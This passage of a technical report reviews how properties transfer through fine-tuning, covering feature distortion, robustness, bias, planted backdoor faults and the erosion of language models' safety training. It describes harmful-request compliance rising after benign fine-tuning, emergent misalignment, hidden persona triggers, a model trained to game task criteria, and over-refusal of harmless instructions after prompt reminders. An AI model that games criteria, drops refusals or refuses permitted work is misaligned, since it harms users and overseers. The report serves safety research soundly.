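final weights = part set by the target data + part of the starting weights that the target data cannot affect

The first part of the formula is the same whatever model the developers start from. The second part comes entirely from the source model, and it can help or harm. If the source model learned about reflective material from construction workers in safety vests, the detector can still use that knowledge to find them, but the vehicle may also brake for reflective road signs. Deep networks are more complicated than this formula, but it predicts many of their successes and failures surprisingly well.

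### How fine-tuning can distort features

In a network with more than one layer, fine-tuning changes the head and the features together, which can cause problems even if the inherited features are good. Suppose the model inherits a single feature, *b*₁ × (outline in daylight) + *b*₂ × (reflection in headlights), with both weights equal to 1, and the head multiplies this feature by *v*. A pedestrian should score 2 both by day, when only the outline is visible, and at night, when only the reflection is. All the target images were taken in the daytime.

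If the developers train only the head, *v* rises to 2 and the night score is also correct. If they train everything, starting from *v* = 0 and taking small steps, *v* and *b*₁ grow together until their product is 2, with *v* at about 1.25 and *b*₁ at about 1.60. No fine-tuning image shows a reflection, so *b*₂ is still 1 and a pedestrian at night scores 1.25. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector would find every pedestrian by day and none at night.

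Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call this effect feature distortion and prove that it occurs in two-layer linear networks. They propose training the head first and then all the weights. In the example, the head would reach 2 in the first stage, leaving no error for the second stage to correct. They tested the idea on real networks with ten kinds of distribution shift.

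| What they trained | Average accuracy on data like the target training data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The last layer, then all the weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The difference was greatest for a network trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning got 55.5 percent of those right, compared with 79.7 percent for training only the last layer. A developer who used an ordinary target test to choose between the two methods would, on average, have picked the one that did worse under shift.

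Overtraining does not explain why full fine-tuning did worse on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues stopped training at the point that gave the best accuracy on that data, which a real developer could not do, and full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3 percent, against 67.1 percent for training the last layer alone. Their direct evidence that fine-tuning distorts features is weaker. In one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13 percent further than those of shifted images. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to less than a tenth.

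Training only the last layer, which keeps the starting features unchanged, has an advantage over full fine-tuning only when those features are good and the distribution shift is large. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely resembles the target data, full fine-tuning scored 92.3 percent and last-layer training scored 82.7 percent.

### Newer models and newer remedies

Vision foundation models have much better features than most earlier networks, but careless fine-tuning can still damage those features. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports results for a model that can classify images from a text description of each class, without any fine-tuning. The table shows how the model performed on four styles of image after it was fine-tuned on one of them.

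| What they trained | Photos: same style | Photos: other styles | Sketches: same style | Sketches: other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 72.8% |
| Only the last layer | 90.4% | 63.1% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| A small added set (LoRA) | 90.6% | 67.1% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| All the weights | 91.7% | 61.4% | 80.7% | 63.0% |

Full fine-tuning on sketches raised accuracy on sketches by 15 points but lowered it by nearly 10 on other styles. LoRA produced a smaller gain on sketches and almost no loss on other styles. Training only the last layer also lowered accuracy on other styles, because that layer fits only the style it was trained on, so freezing the earlier layers does not fully prevent the loss. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, longer training lowered accuracy under distribution shift for every method.

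Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found a very different ranking. They used seven methods to fine-tune 231 models from a network pre-trained on 14 million labelled images. On their measure of performance under shift, last-layer training had the lowest average, 61 percent, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73 percent. Perhaps their starting network, which had learned mostly from photographs, lacked good features for drawings and needed retraining in every layer. That would fit Kumar and colleagues' first condition, but the starting models and training procedures differ in too many ways to be sure. Developers shouldn't assume that a ranking from one starting model holds for another.

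Other remedies try to keep the model close to its starting point. One is to average the original and fine-tuned weights. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) credits this method with a good balance between accuracy on the target data and accuracy under shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) argues that existing penalties for departing from the starting model do not achieve both kinds of accuracy satisfactorily, and that controlling changes in the function the model computes is better.

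Training the head first also works less well when the task needs a feature that the starting model lacks. If the model has no feature for electric scooters, for example, a head trained by itself will give too much weight to the nearest substitutes, such as bicycles, and full fine-tuning will then start from a poor head. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that already has *m* correct features and needs one more, which a spare neuron can learn. They let the head adapt much faster than the features and give the spare neuron very small starting weights. In their setting, a neuron 100 times smaller than the others changes direction 10,000 times faster for the same push from the data, so the spare neuron learns the missing feature before the others have changed noticeably.

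The number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows with the number of inputs but not with *m*, so a rich starting model does not increase it. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, perfect labels and features that do not overlap. It supports training different layers at different speeds, but its guarantees do not extend to road images.

### New conditions and old biases

Pre-training can help a model handle conditions missing from the target data, but it helps much less with misleading patterns in those data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed this by fitting a line to the accuracies of models trained from scratch, as in the "accuracy on the line" studies, and measuring how far above it pre-trained models scored.

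The study compared 55 pre-trained models with 78 trained from scratch. On sketches of ImageNet objects, some of the pre-trained models were well above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs much like the originals, none of them was more than 1.8 percentage points above it. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion captioned images.

The team then altered ImageNet in ways that separate the two kinds of shift. Pre-training helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had a colour tint absent from the fine-tuning data. It gave almost no benefit when each class had its own tint in the fine-tuning data and the tints no longer matched the classes in the test, or when only the class frequencies changed. As the formula predicts, the fine-tuning data determine how the model treats conditions they contain, and the starting weights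 matter only for other conditions. A developer who fine-tunes on bears photographed in snow therefore shouldn't expect a larger pre-trained model to remove the shortcut.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their finding a rule of thumb, and one of their results does not fit it well. They used a classifier to pick out the ImageNet-V2 images that looked least like ImageNet. Under that rule, pre-training should have helped on these images, but they found very little benefit. They suggest that the images are just harder, rather than new in kind.

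The rule can guide data collection. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men, and models trained on it do badly on blond men. Pre-training barely helped. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on just 64 images, 32 photographs of women and a copy of each edited to change the hair colour, produced a model with high overall accuracy and much better accuracy on its worst group, even though the 64 images included no men. Models trained from scratch needed many more of these edited pairs to reach similar accuracy.

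A small set of carefully chosen images can be better training data than a large biased one if the starting model already handles the variety that the small set lacks. Supporting a claim about the failure rate still takes just as many test images.

### Resistance to small changes

A model is adversarially robust if it resists tiny image changes designed to cause an error. Developers usually achieve this with adversarial training, which is slow and needs a lot of data, so they would like to do it once and reuse the result.

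In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) took a network trained to recognise 100 kinds of small image and adapted it to ten other kinds using only ordinary images. Their attack could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. When they retrained all the weights, they added a penalty for features that moved away from the source network's.

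| Source network | What they trained | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Only the last layer | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| Robust | Only the last layer | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Robust | All the weights, strong penalty | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Robust | All the weights, medium penalty | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Robust | All the weights, weak penalty | 86.15% | 4.70% |
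| Robust | All the weights, almost no penalty | 89.07% | 0.61% |

Fine-tuned models kept their robustness when their features stayed close to the original ones and lost almost all of it when the features were free to change. The last row should worry anyone reusing a safety argument, because that model had the best ordinary test score despite losing almost all its robustness. A safety case that cites the source network's robustness would need a new attack test after any such retraining. The safety training of language models has a similar problem.

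Even where robustness survived transfer, it was weaker than robustness trained directly on the target data. A similar network adversarially trained on the ten target classes reached 45.84 percent accuracy under attack. With very few images per class, however, training a new head on robust ImageNet features gave higher accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images than adversarial training did. Robustness also transferred better between similar datasets, which is one reason to measure similarity before a transfer.

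Robust source models may be useful even to developers who aren't worried about attacks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 new tasks. With only the last layer trained on CIFAR-10, the same ten classes as in the table, a robust network reached 95.5 percent accuracy and an ordinary one 81.3 percent. After full fine-tuning, the robust networks did slightly better or about as well on most tasks.

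This seems to contradict Shafahi and colleagues, whose robust source networks gave lower ordinary accuracy. A likely reason is that Salman and colleagues chose the best level of robustness for each task, which was low for most tasks. They measured accuracy after the transfer but not whether the robustness survived it, so their results do not support claims about resistance to attacks.

Even a network without adversarial training has some resistance to very weak attacks, and fine-tuning changes that resistance. Li and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during training with an attack that could change each pixel by at most one step out of 255. On a dataset of 256 kinds of object, several methods reached about 90 percent ordinary accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25 percent around step 400, then fell to about 10 percent by the end of training.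 Accuracy under ordinary distribution shift did not fall similarly, so evidence about one kind of robustness does not carry over to the other.

They attribute the decline to the number of weak clues that a model combines. In a simplified version of their argument, each clue is only slightly higher on average for one class than for the other, and the model averages *n* of them. The model reaches 99 percent accuracy when each clue's average for a class lies 2.33/√*n* standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes. That distance is 0.23 with 100 clues and 0.023 with 10,000. An attacker who shifts every clue by twice this distance toward the other class reverses almost all the answers. A model that relies on more and weaker clues can therefore be just as accurate but much easier to fool.

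Ordinary image processing can also cause errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast. The edits changed the models' features and lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them. A carmaker's classifier built on such features would inherit this sensitivity, so changing the camera's compression settings could make it less accurate. Liu and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning method to reduce the sensitivity without making the features less useful.

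Researchers have no standard method for fine-tuning a robust model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) notes that they disagree about what training should minimise. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning worked better across new datasets when it kept the original training objective, which matches images with captions, instead of switching to ordinary classification.

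### Unwanted correlations

A developer may remove every misleading pattern from the target data and still end up with a biased model. Salman, Jain and colleagues first showed this with an artificial bias in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained networks on the altered data, and adapted them to tasks whose data contained no such squares. When the team added the square to test images, these networks made more errors than networks first trained on unaltered ImageNet. The effect was strongest when only the last layer was retrained, but full fine-tuning did not remove it. Altering more of the source images did not consistently strengthen the effect.

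The same thing happened with ordinary objects. In one source dataset, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. The team then fine-tuned the network on pictures of dogs and cats without people. Its answers still depended heavily on whether a person was present, whichever layers the team had retrained.

The most realistic test used source data that nobody had tampered with. Standard ImageNet networks associate a yellow circle with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and pasted yellow circles onto the test images. The circles distorted the fine-tuned network's answers but not those of a network trained from scratch. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned network inherited the association, because both networks learned the task from the same target data.

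In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) accept that biases transfer but argue that the right target data can usually correct them. They built a starting model with a strong gender bias by training it to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 facial attributes, with 1,024 images for each. For seven attributes, the result was no more biased than with less biased starting models, but for the other four, including earrings and bags under the eyes, it was more biased.

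A fine-tuned model was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was closely linked to gender in the target data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few target images. The choice of starting model stopped affecting the bias at about 512 target images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

They then adjusted the target data. In one experiment, women made up 20 percent of the faces with eye bags, and the false detection rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30 percent cut the difference to 27 points without reducing the AUC of 0.88. At 40 percent, the difference fell to 5 points and the AUC to 0.85. Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less.

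A few fine-tuning images can also make up for a group being rare in the starting model's training data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two models on 128 pictures of household objects, a tenth of them from a geographically varied collection, and tested them on that collection. A model pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, got 8.4 percent right, and one pre-trained on more varied photographs got 13.1 percent. Replacing about 13 of the 128 pictures with more varied ones raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7 percent. The choice of those few pictures mattered more than the choice of starting model, although all of these scores are too low for use in a car.

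The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and Russakovsky always retrained the whole network, and they attribute the persistent biases in the earlier work to frozen layers. Salman and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they scattered yellow squares evenly across the target classes, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) gives a recent example of correction. The study includes Phikon-v2, one of the pathology models that recognised the medical centre. On one dataset, the groups formed by its features originally matched the medical centres with a score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and matched the presence of cancer with a score of 0.00. After fine-tuning for robustness, the match with the biological class was 0.67. Every model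 in the study improved in overall ranking, with no observed loss of performance.

Correcting the fine-tuning data can also leave some bias in place. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes text models that gave too much weight to particular words. Reweighting the fine-tuning data weakened this bias, but very strong evidence of it remained on two of the datasets. Models trained from scratch were biased too, so the bias did not necessarily come from the starting model. On a third dataset, the pre-trained models were the only ones without strong evidence of bias.

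All these corrections require the developer to know which bias to look for. The mix of training images that best overwrites a bias may also differ from the mix the model will receive in operation, so developers still need a separate, representative test set to support a claim about its failure rate.

### Faults that a target test cannot show

The yellow squares imitate a backdoor, a planted fault that stays hidden until a chosen pattern appears. Planted faults can survive fine-tuning, even if the target data are clean and the developers retrain every layer. Salman and colleagues used fairly small image networks, so their experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with today's models.

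A test set drawn from the target data can easily miss an inherited fault, for the same reason that fine-tuning can fail to remove it. In the simple detector, *w*₂ applies only to reflective material. If no test image contains any, the detector gets the same score whether *w*₂ is 3, 0 or −3, even though at −3 it could miss every construction worker in a safety vest. Testing on 3 million images without reflective material instead of 30,000 would not reveal the fault.

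How much this matters depends on how often such workers appear on the road, which engineers can measure. Nobody can measure how often the pattern that triggers a planted fault will appear, because an attacker decides when to use it.

Engineers can look for inherited faults by taking test images, adding patterns they already suspect, and comparing the fine-tuned model's results with those of a model trained from scratch. Salman and colleagues did this with a yellow circle.

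The thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that models built on a public network may inherit its vulnerabilities to attack. Two detectors that a carmaker uses as backups for each other could therefore fail together if both started from the same network, even if separate teams fine-tuned them on separate data.

### Which properties transfer

Pre-training can improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. Wang and Russakovsky cite 2019 work by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that fine-tuned models produced better uncertainty estimates than models trained from scratch, even when they were no more accurate. But a fine-tuned model does not necessarily inherit the source model's calibration, because the new head replaces the weights that produced the original confidence scores. Alert thresholds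 for Epic's fine-tuned model varied widely between hospitals, so developers should check both calibration and thresholds after every adaptation.

| Property | Does it transfer? | Under what conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | Often, in part | Good starting features help with conditions missing from the target data, but full fine-tuning can distort them. Pre-training does little about biases in the target data. | Experiments on many image datasets and proofs for simple models (Kumar and colleagues; Cohen-Wang and colleagues), with a conflicting ranking of methods from Li and colleagues |
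| Robustness to small changes | In part | It survives if the features stay close to the source model's, and unrestricted retraining can erase it. | Direct attack tests on small images (Shafahi and colleagues) |
| Calibration | Not established | Pre-training may improve uncertainty estimates, but the new head needs its own check. | Second-hand, from earlier work cited by Wang and Russakovsky |
| Bias | It can | It is more likely with frozen layers, few target images or a strong correlation in the target data. Suitable target data and full fine-tuning can often correct a known bias. | Controlled experiments on image networks (Salman and colleagues, 2022; Wang and Russakovsky) |
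| Planted faults | They can | They can survive full fine-tuning on clean data, though less strongly than when only the last layer changes. | Artificial patterns in fairly small image networks (Salman and colleagues, 2022) |

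## Does a language model's safety training survive adaptation to a specialist field?

Pre-training alone does not make a language model safe, so developers train it further to decline harmful requests, be honest about what it doesn't know and avoid dangerous advice. If a hospital or law firm then fine-tunes the model on its own data, this changes some of the weights that produce the safe behaviour. The model may lose that behaviour as a result, much as an image network can lose its robustness.

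What counts as harmful depends partly on the field. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on the professional codes of American doctors, American lawyers and financial analysts. The researchers collected 2,635 requests that would break one of these codes, and kept a request only if three experts in the field all agreed that it did. One request was for advice on showing clients only the profitable years in a performance report. A general test of harmful requests could easily cover bombs and burglaries but include nothing like this.

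### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. They suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

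Newer models have the same weakness, but it depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Three of their five datasets contain general or programming instructions, and the other two contain school maths problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the chat models complied with after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

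| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After general or programming instructions | After maths or medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Perhaps the instruction data do more damage because they pair many kinds of request with a willing answer, while exam questions look nothing like a harmful request. If so, a hospital that trains a chatbot on conversations with patients should expect results closer to the third column than the fourth. The maths problems were the one exception among the task datasets, raising compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points in the model OLMo-2-13B.

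Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models still internally distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes' AUC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The signal was weaker just before the answer begins, where the probes typically missed 39 percent of harmful requests in versions with weaker refusals.

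Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation, at least for these models. Fine-tuning seems to preserve the models' distinction between harmful and harmless requests but weaken its effect on their answers. But a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Medicine, law and finance

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) measured small language models' refusals and truthfulness before and after adaptation to three regulated fields. The refusal test has 200 harmful requests. The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that often lead language models to give fluent but false answers, and higher scores are better. Each result is an average over three training runs.

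| Model and field | Harmful requests not refused, before → after | TruthfulQA score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 1.5% → 11.8% | 0.531 → 0.462 |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | 1.5% → 2.2% | 0.531 → 0.523 |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.531 → 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 8.5% → 13.3% | 0.434 → 0.408 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, law | 8.5% → 10.2% | 0.434 → 0.456 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 8.5% → 11.2% | 0.434 → 0.456 |

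Most of these losses are small, and Llama became slightly more truthful in two fields. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall.

The healthcare data weakened Gemma's refusals the most, although they consisted largely of MedQA questions, the kind that Cao and colleagues found almost harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports weaker refusals after fine-tuning on MedQA. Paramkusham may have found more damage than Cao and colleagues because the training was longer, with three passes through 9,502 examples, whereas Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples. The scoring may also explain the difference, since Paramkusham counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, even if it was useless to the person asking. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that exam-style data are safe.

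The scoring caused a more serious problem in the first version of the paper. After fine-tuning on legal data, Llama did not refuse 10.2 percent of harmful requests, but the paper gave the figure as 70.2 percent and reported that legal data had destroyed the model's refusals. The scoring program had missed many refusals because the fine-tuned model often wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe and the program recognised only straight ones.

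Studies of published medical models show much larger differences. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries, many of which look like ordinary clinical or educational questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of them. Among medical models based on Llama 3.1, the figure was 4.8 percent for one, 23.9 percent for Aloe and 61.2 percent for UltraMedical. These figures matter to a hospital choosing a model, but they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on safety training, because developers can also build a medical model from a version of Llama that never had any.

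UltraMedical did better on a different test, in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). Models were given 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their general counterparts, and the average difference was small and not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models were safer, while the Aloe models were less safe.

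This may be partly because the general models already did poorly on this test, so their safety had less room to fall. Every Llama model in the study violated medical ethics in response to more than 60 percent of the instructions. A model that refuses nearly every dangerous medical question may still produce a plan for disconnecting a patient's equipment, so a safety case needs tests that match how people will use the model.

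General tests can also miss problems within the specialist field. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a medical version of Llama 2 refused all 100 requests in a general test but failed to refuse 28.8 percent of harmful medical requests.

Refusals are only part of safe behaviour. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested models on clinical cases in which the patient's account contradicts the medical findings, such as a patient who denies drinking despite signs of alcohol-related liver damage. Qwen3-8B abandoned 9 of its 33 correct judgments (27 percent) when it read the patient's account. A medically fine-tuned version abandoned 14 of 28 (50 percent). Chance could explain part of the difference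 because the numbers are small, but an exam-style test would not have measured this problem.

There is less evidence about honesty in other fields. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that financial fine-tuning pushed a model's summaries towards standard financial narratives and that extra training with numbers did not necessarily reduce the risk of invented figures.

### Emergent misalignment

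Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. As *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned on tests unrelated to programming. Models trained on matched control data did not, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect.

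Other researchers have since produced it in models of several families and sizes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they have used incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless or unrelated data. Incorrect advice is the most relevant to specialist fields, because a medical dataset could plausibly contain many wrong answers by accident.

According to the same paper, the effect has no single rate because the rate depends on the fine-tuning data, the model and the training set-up. Two models with the same rate can also misbehave in different ways. The paper's definition of the effect excludes bad answers that merely repeat the training topic, such as insecure code inserted into a reply about cooking, or that reflect a loss of ability.

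One proposed mechanism is that the model adopts a persona. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that Wang and others found internal features that they interpreted as misaligned personas. The activity of one, a "toxic persona", was the best predictor of emergent misalignment. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a persona that would write such code, and the model then answers other questions in that persona too.

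In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence that fits this idea. Narrow fine-tuning changed the models' internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The fine-tuned models were more misaligned on some questions than others, and the original model's internal activity could help predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer each one. The team also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned.

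In the simple pedestrian detector, fine-tuning changed only the weights that the target data used. A language model uses many of the same weights for every topic, so training on code can change its answers about medicine. A test set that covers only the target task can't detect such a change. For example, a law firm might find that its model has become better at classifying contracts and never learn that the model's answers to distressed clients have become worse.

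### When clean data make things worse

Removing bad examples from the data may not be enough to prevent all this. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that examples with little effect by themselves changed a model's behaviour once the team added clean examples.

An earlier study had found that obsolete bird names could make GPT-4.1 adopt a 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird name, all from a user called Michael and all answered with an obsolete name. The model showed the persona in only 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael's general questions. When the team added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with current names, the rate rose to 71.9 percent for Michael but stayed low for other users.

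Their proposed explanation is that Michael and questions about birds always appear together in the first dataset. The data therefore doesn't show which of them should trigger old-fashioned language, and training tends to link it to the bird questions. The general test questions don't mention birds, so the persona rarely appears. The added examples pair bird questions with modern answers, so only Michael can account for the old-fashioned language.

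Engineers normally add contrasting examples to remove a shortcut, as with pictures of bears without snow. Here the contrast created one.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for low-stakes tasks, each with an instruction that encouraged this. When tested with the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When ordinary answers replaced four-fifths of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate did not rise under an ordinary instruction, so a standard safety test would have missed the change.

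Clarke and colleagues worked with small models. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the problematic ones, and it required some feature, such as the name Michael, that appeared only in the problematic examples. Real datasets often have such features, because examples from one supplier may share a format or a phrase.

As Clarke and colleagues warn, the same examples can have little effect in one training set and create hidden misalignment in another. Inspecting examples one by one therefore does not show that a dataset is safe. Alpaca and every modern bird name would pass such an inspection. Inspection can also raise concerns about data that do little harm. Paramkusham added misleading statements to about 60 percent of the training examples in some runs, which made no consistent difference to refusals or truthfulness. Removing harmful examples is still worthwhile,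 but the evidence for a safety case has to come from testing the model trained on the final mixture. If developers later add more data, even clean data, the earlier test no longer covers the resulting model.

### What the countermeasures cost

**Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data** helps, but it doesn't fully restore refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 500 examples of refused requests to Alpaca, the rate of the most harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still far above the original 5.5 percent. Doubling the examples to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

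Poorly chosen safety examples can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Paramkusham used the preferred answers from a well-known dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, most of which are helpful answers rather than refusals. When Gemma was trained on healthcare data, using these examples raised the share of harmful requests it did not refuse by a further 45 percentage points. Training on the safety examples alone raised that share from 1.5 to 24.5 percent.

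Safety examples from the field itself may work better. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) gives sample answers to risky healthcare prompts. The original models accepted these prompts or answered with a caution, but after training on healthcare risks they mostly refused.

**Limiting which weights change** reduces the damage, but LoRA is not enough by itself. Cao and colleagues' Llama model complied with 53.5 to 84.4 percent of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, and with 34.0 to 59.0 percent after LoRA. *RefusalGuard* goes further by preserving the internal patterns linked to refusal while the model trains. It kept refusal rates high after training on each of the three harmless datasets tested, and did only slightly worse than ordinary LoRA on the target tasks. *Unforgotten Safety*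 (2025) treats the loss of safety as forgetting and adapts methods designed to help models retain old skills.

Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues compare the original model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference gives a direction, *r*, associated with refusal. Without further training, they then edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer whose output was *h* produces *h* + β*r* instead, where β is meant to be large for harmful prompts and close to zero for harmless ones.

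| Model and field | Harmful requests in the field not refused, before → after repair | Change in wrongly refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.78% → 11.56% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.45% → 7.05% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.44% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.83% → 7.04% | +1.3 points |

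The repair usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss was five percentage points, for the Gemma finance model on a general reading test. The repair's success fits the probe results, since it strengthens refusals without reteaching the model which requests are harmful. But the repaired models still failed to refuse between 5 and 12 percent of harmful requests in their fields. Chhabra and colleagues compare them only with the unrepaired versions, so the results don't show whether the repair restored the level of safety the models had before specialist training.

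Tests of any countermeasure must include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of refusals. One older steering method in the same comparison raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by an average of 94 percentage points. A short reminder in the prompt can also cause over-refusal. When Nakao and Takemoto reminded 17 of the least safe models to behave responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. One small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7 percent of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3 percent.

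**Repeating the safety tests after adaptation** shows whether the other measures worked, but doesn't itself make the model safer. The main cost is building a good test for the field. Hui and colleagues spent more than $18,000 on expert annotation for theirs. Even if a model refuses all 200 requests in a test, the 3/*p* rule supports only the claim that its failure rate on similar requests is below 1.5 percent.

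Developers also need to test the exact model they intend to release. Paramkusham trained Gemma three times on the same mix of financial data and safety examples, changing only the random seed. The three versions failed to refuse 2.0, 15.0 and 69.5 percent of harmful requests.

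## Can a failed transfer be predicted before deployment?

Developers usually find out that a model fails in a new setting by testing it there, which requires labelled data from that setting. Predicting the failure by comparing the old and new data would take less effort. The main obstacle, which Ashmore and colleagues listed as an open problem, was that nobody had a meaningful way to measure how similar two settings are when each input consists of very many numbers.

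Comparing images pixel by pixel does not work. Two photographs of the same empty road at noon and at dusk differ in nearly all of their six million pixel values, whereas adding a distant child changes only a few hundred. Any simple distance measure would rate the change in light as larger, although the child matters more for driving. Researchers have therefore looked for comparisons based on a few chosen features of the data, or on how a model responds to the data.

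### Combinations missing from the source data

Ordinary combinatorial coverage compares a dataset with all valid combinations of conditions. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it to compare two datasets with each other. Their measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of the target data's combinations that never occur in the source data:

(number of combinations in the target but not the source) / (number of combinations in the target)

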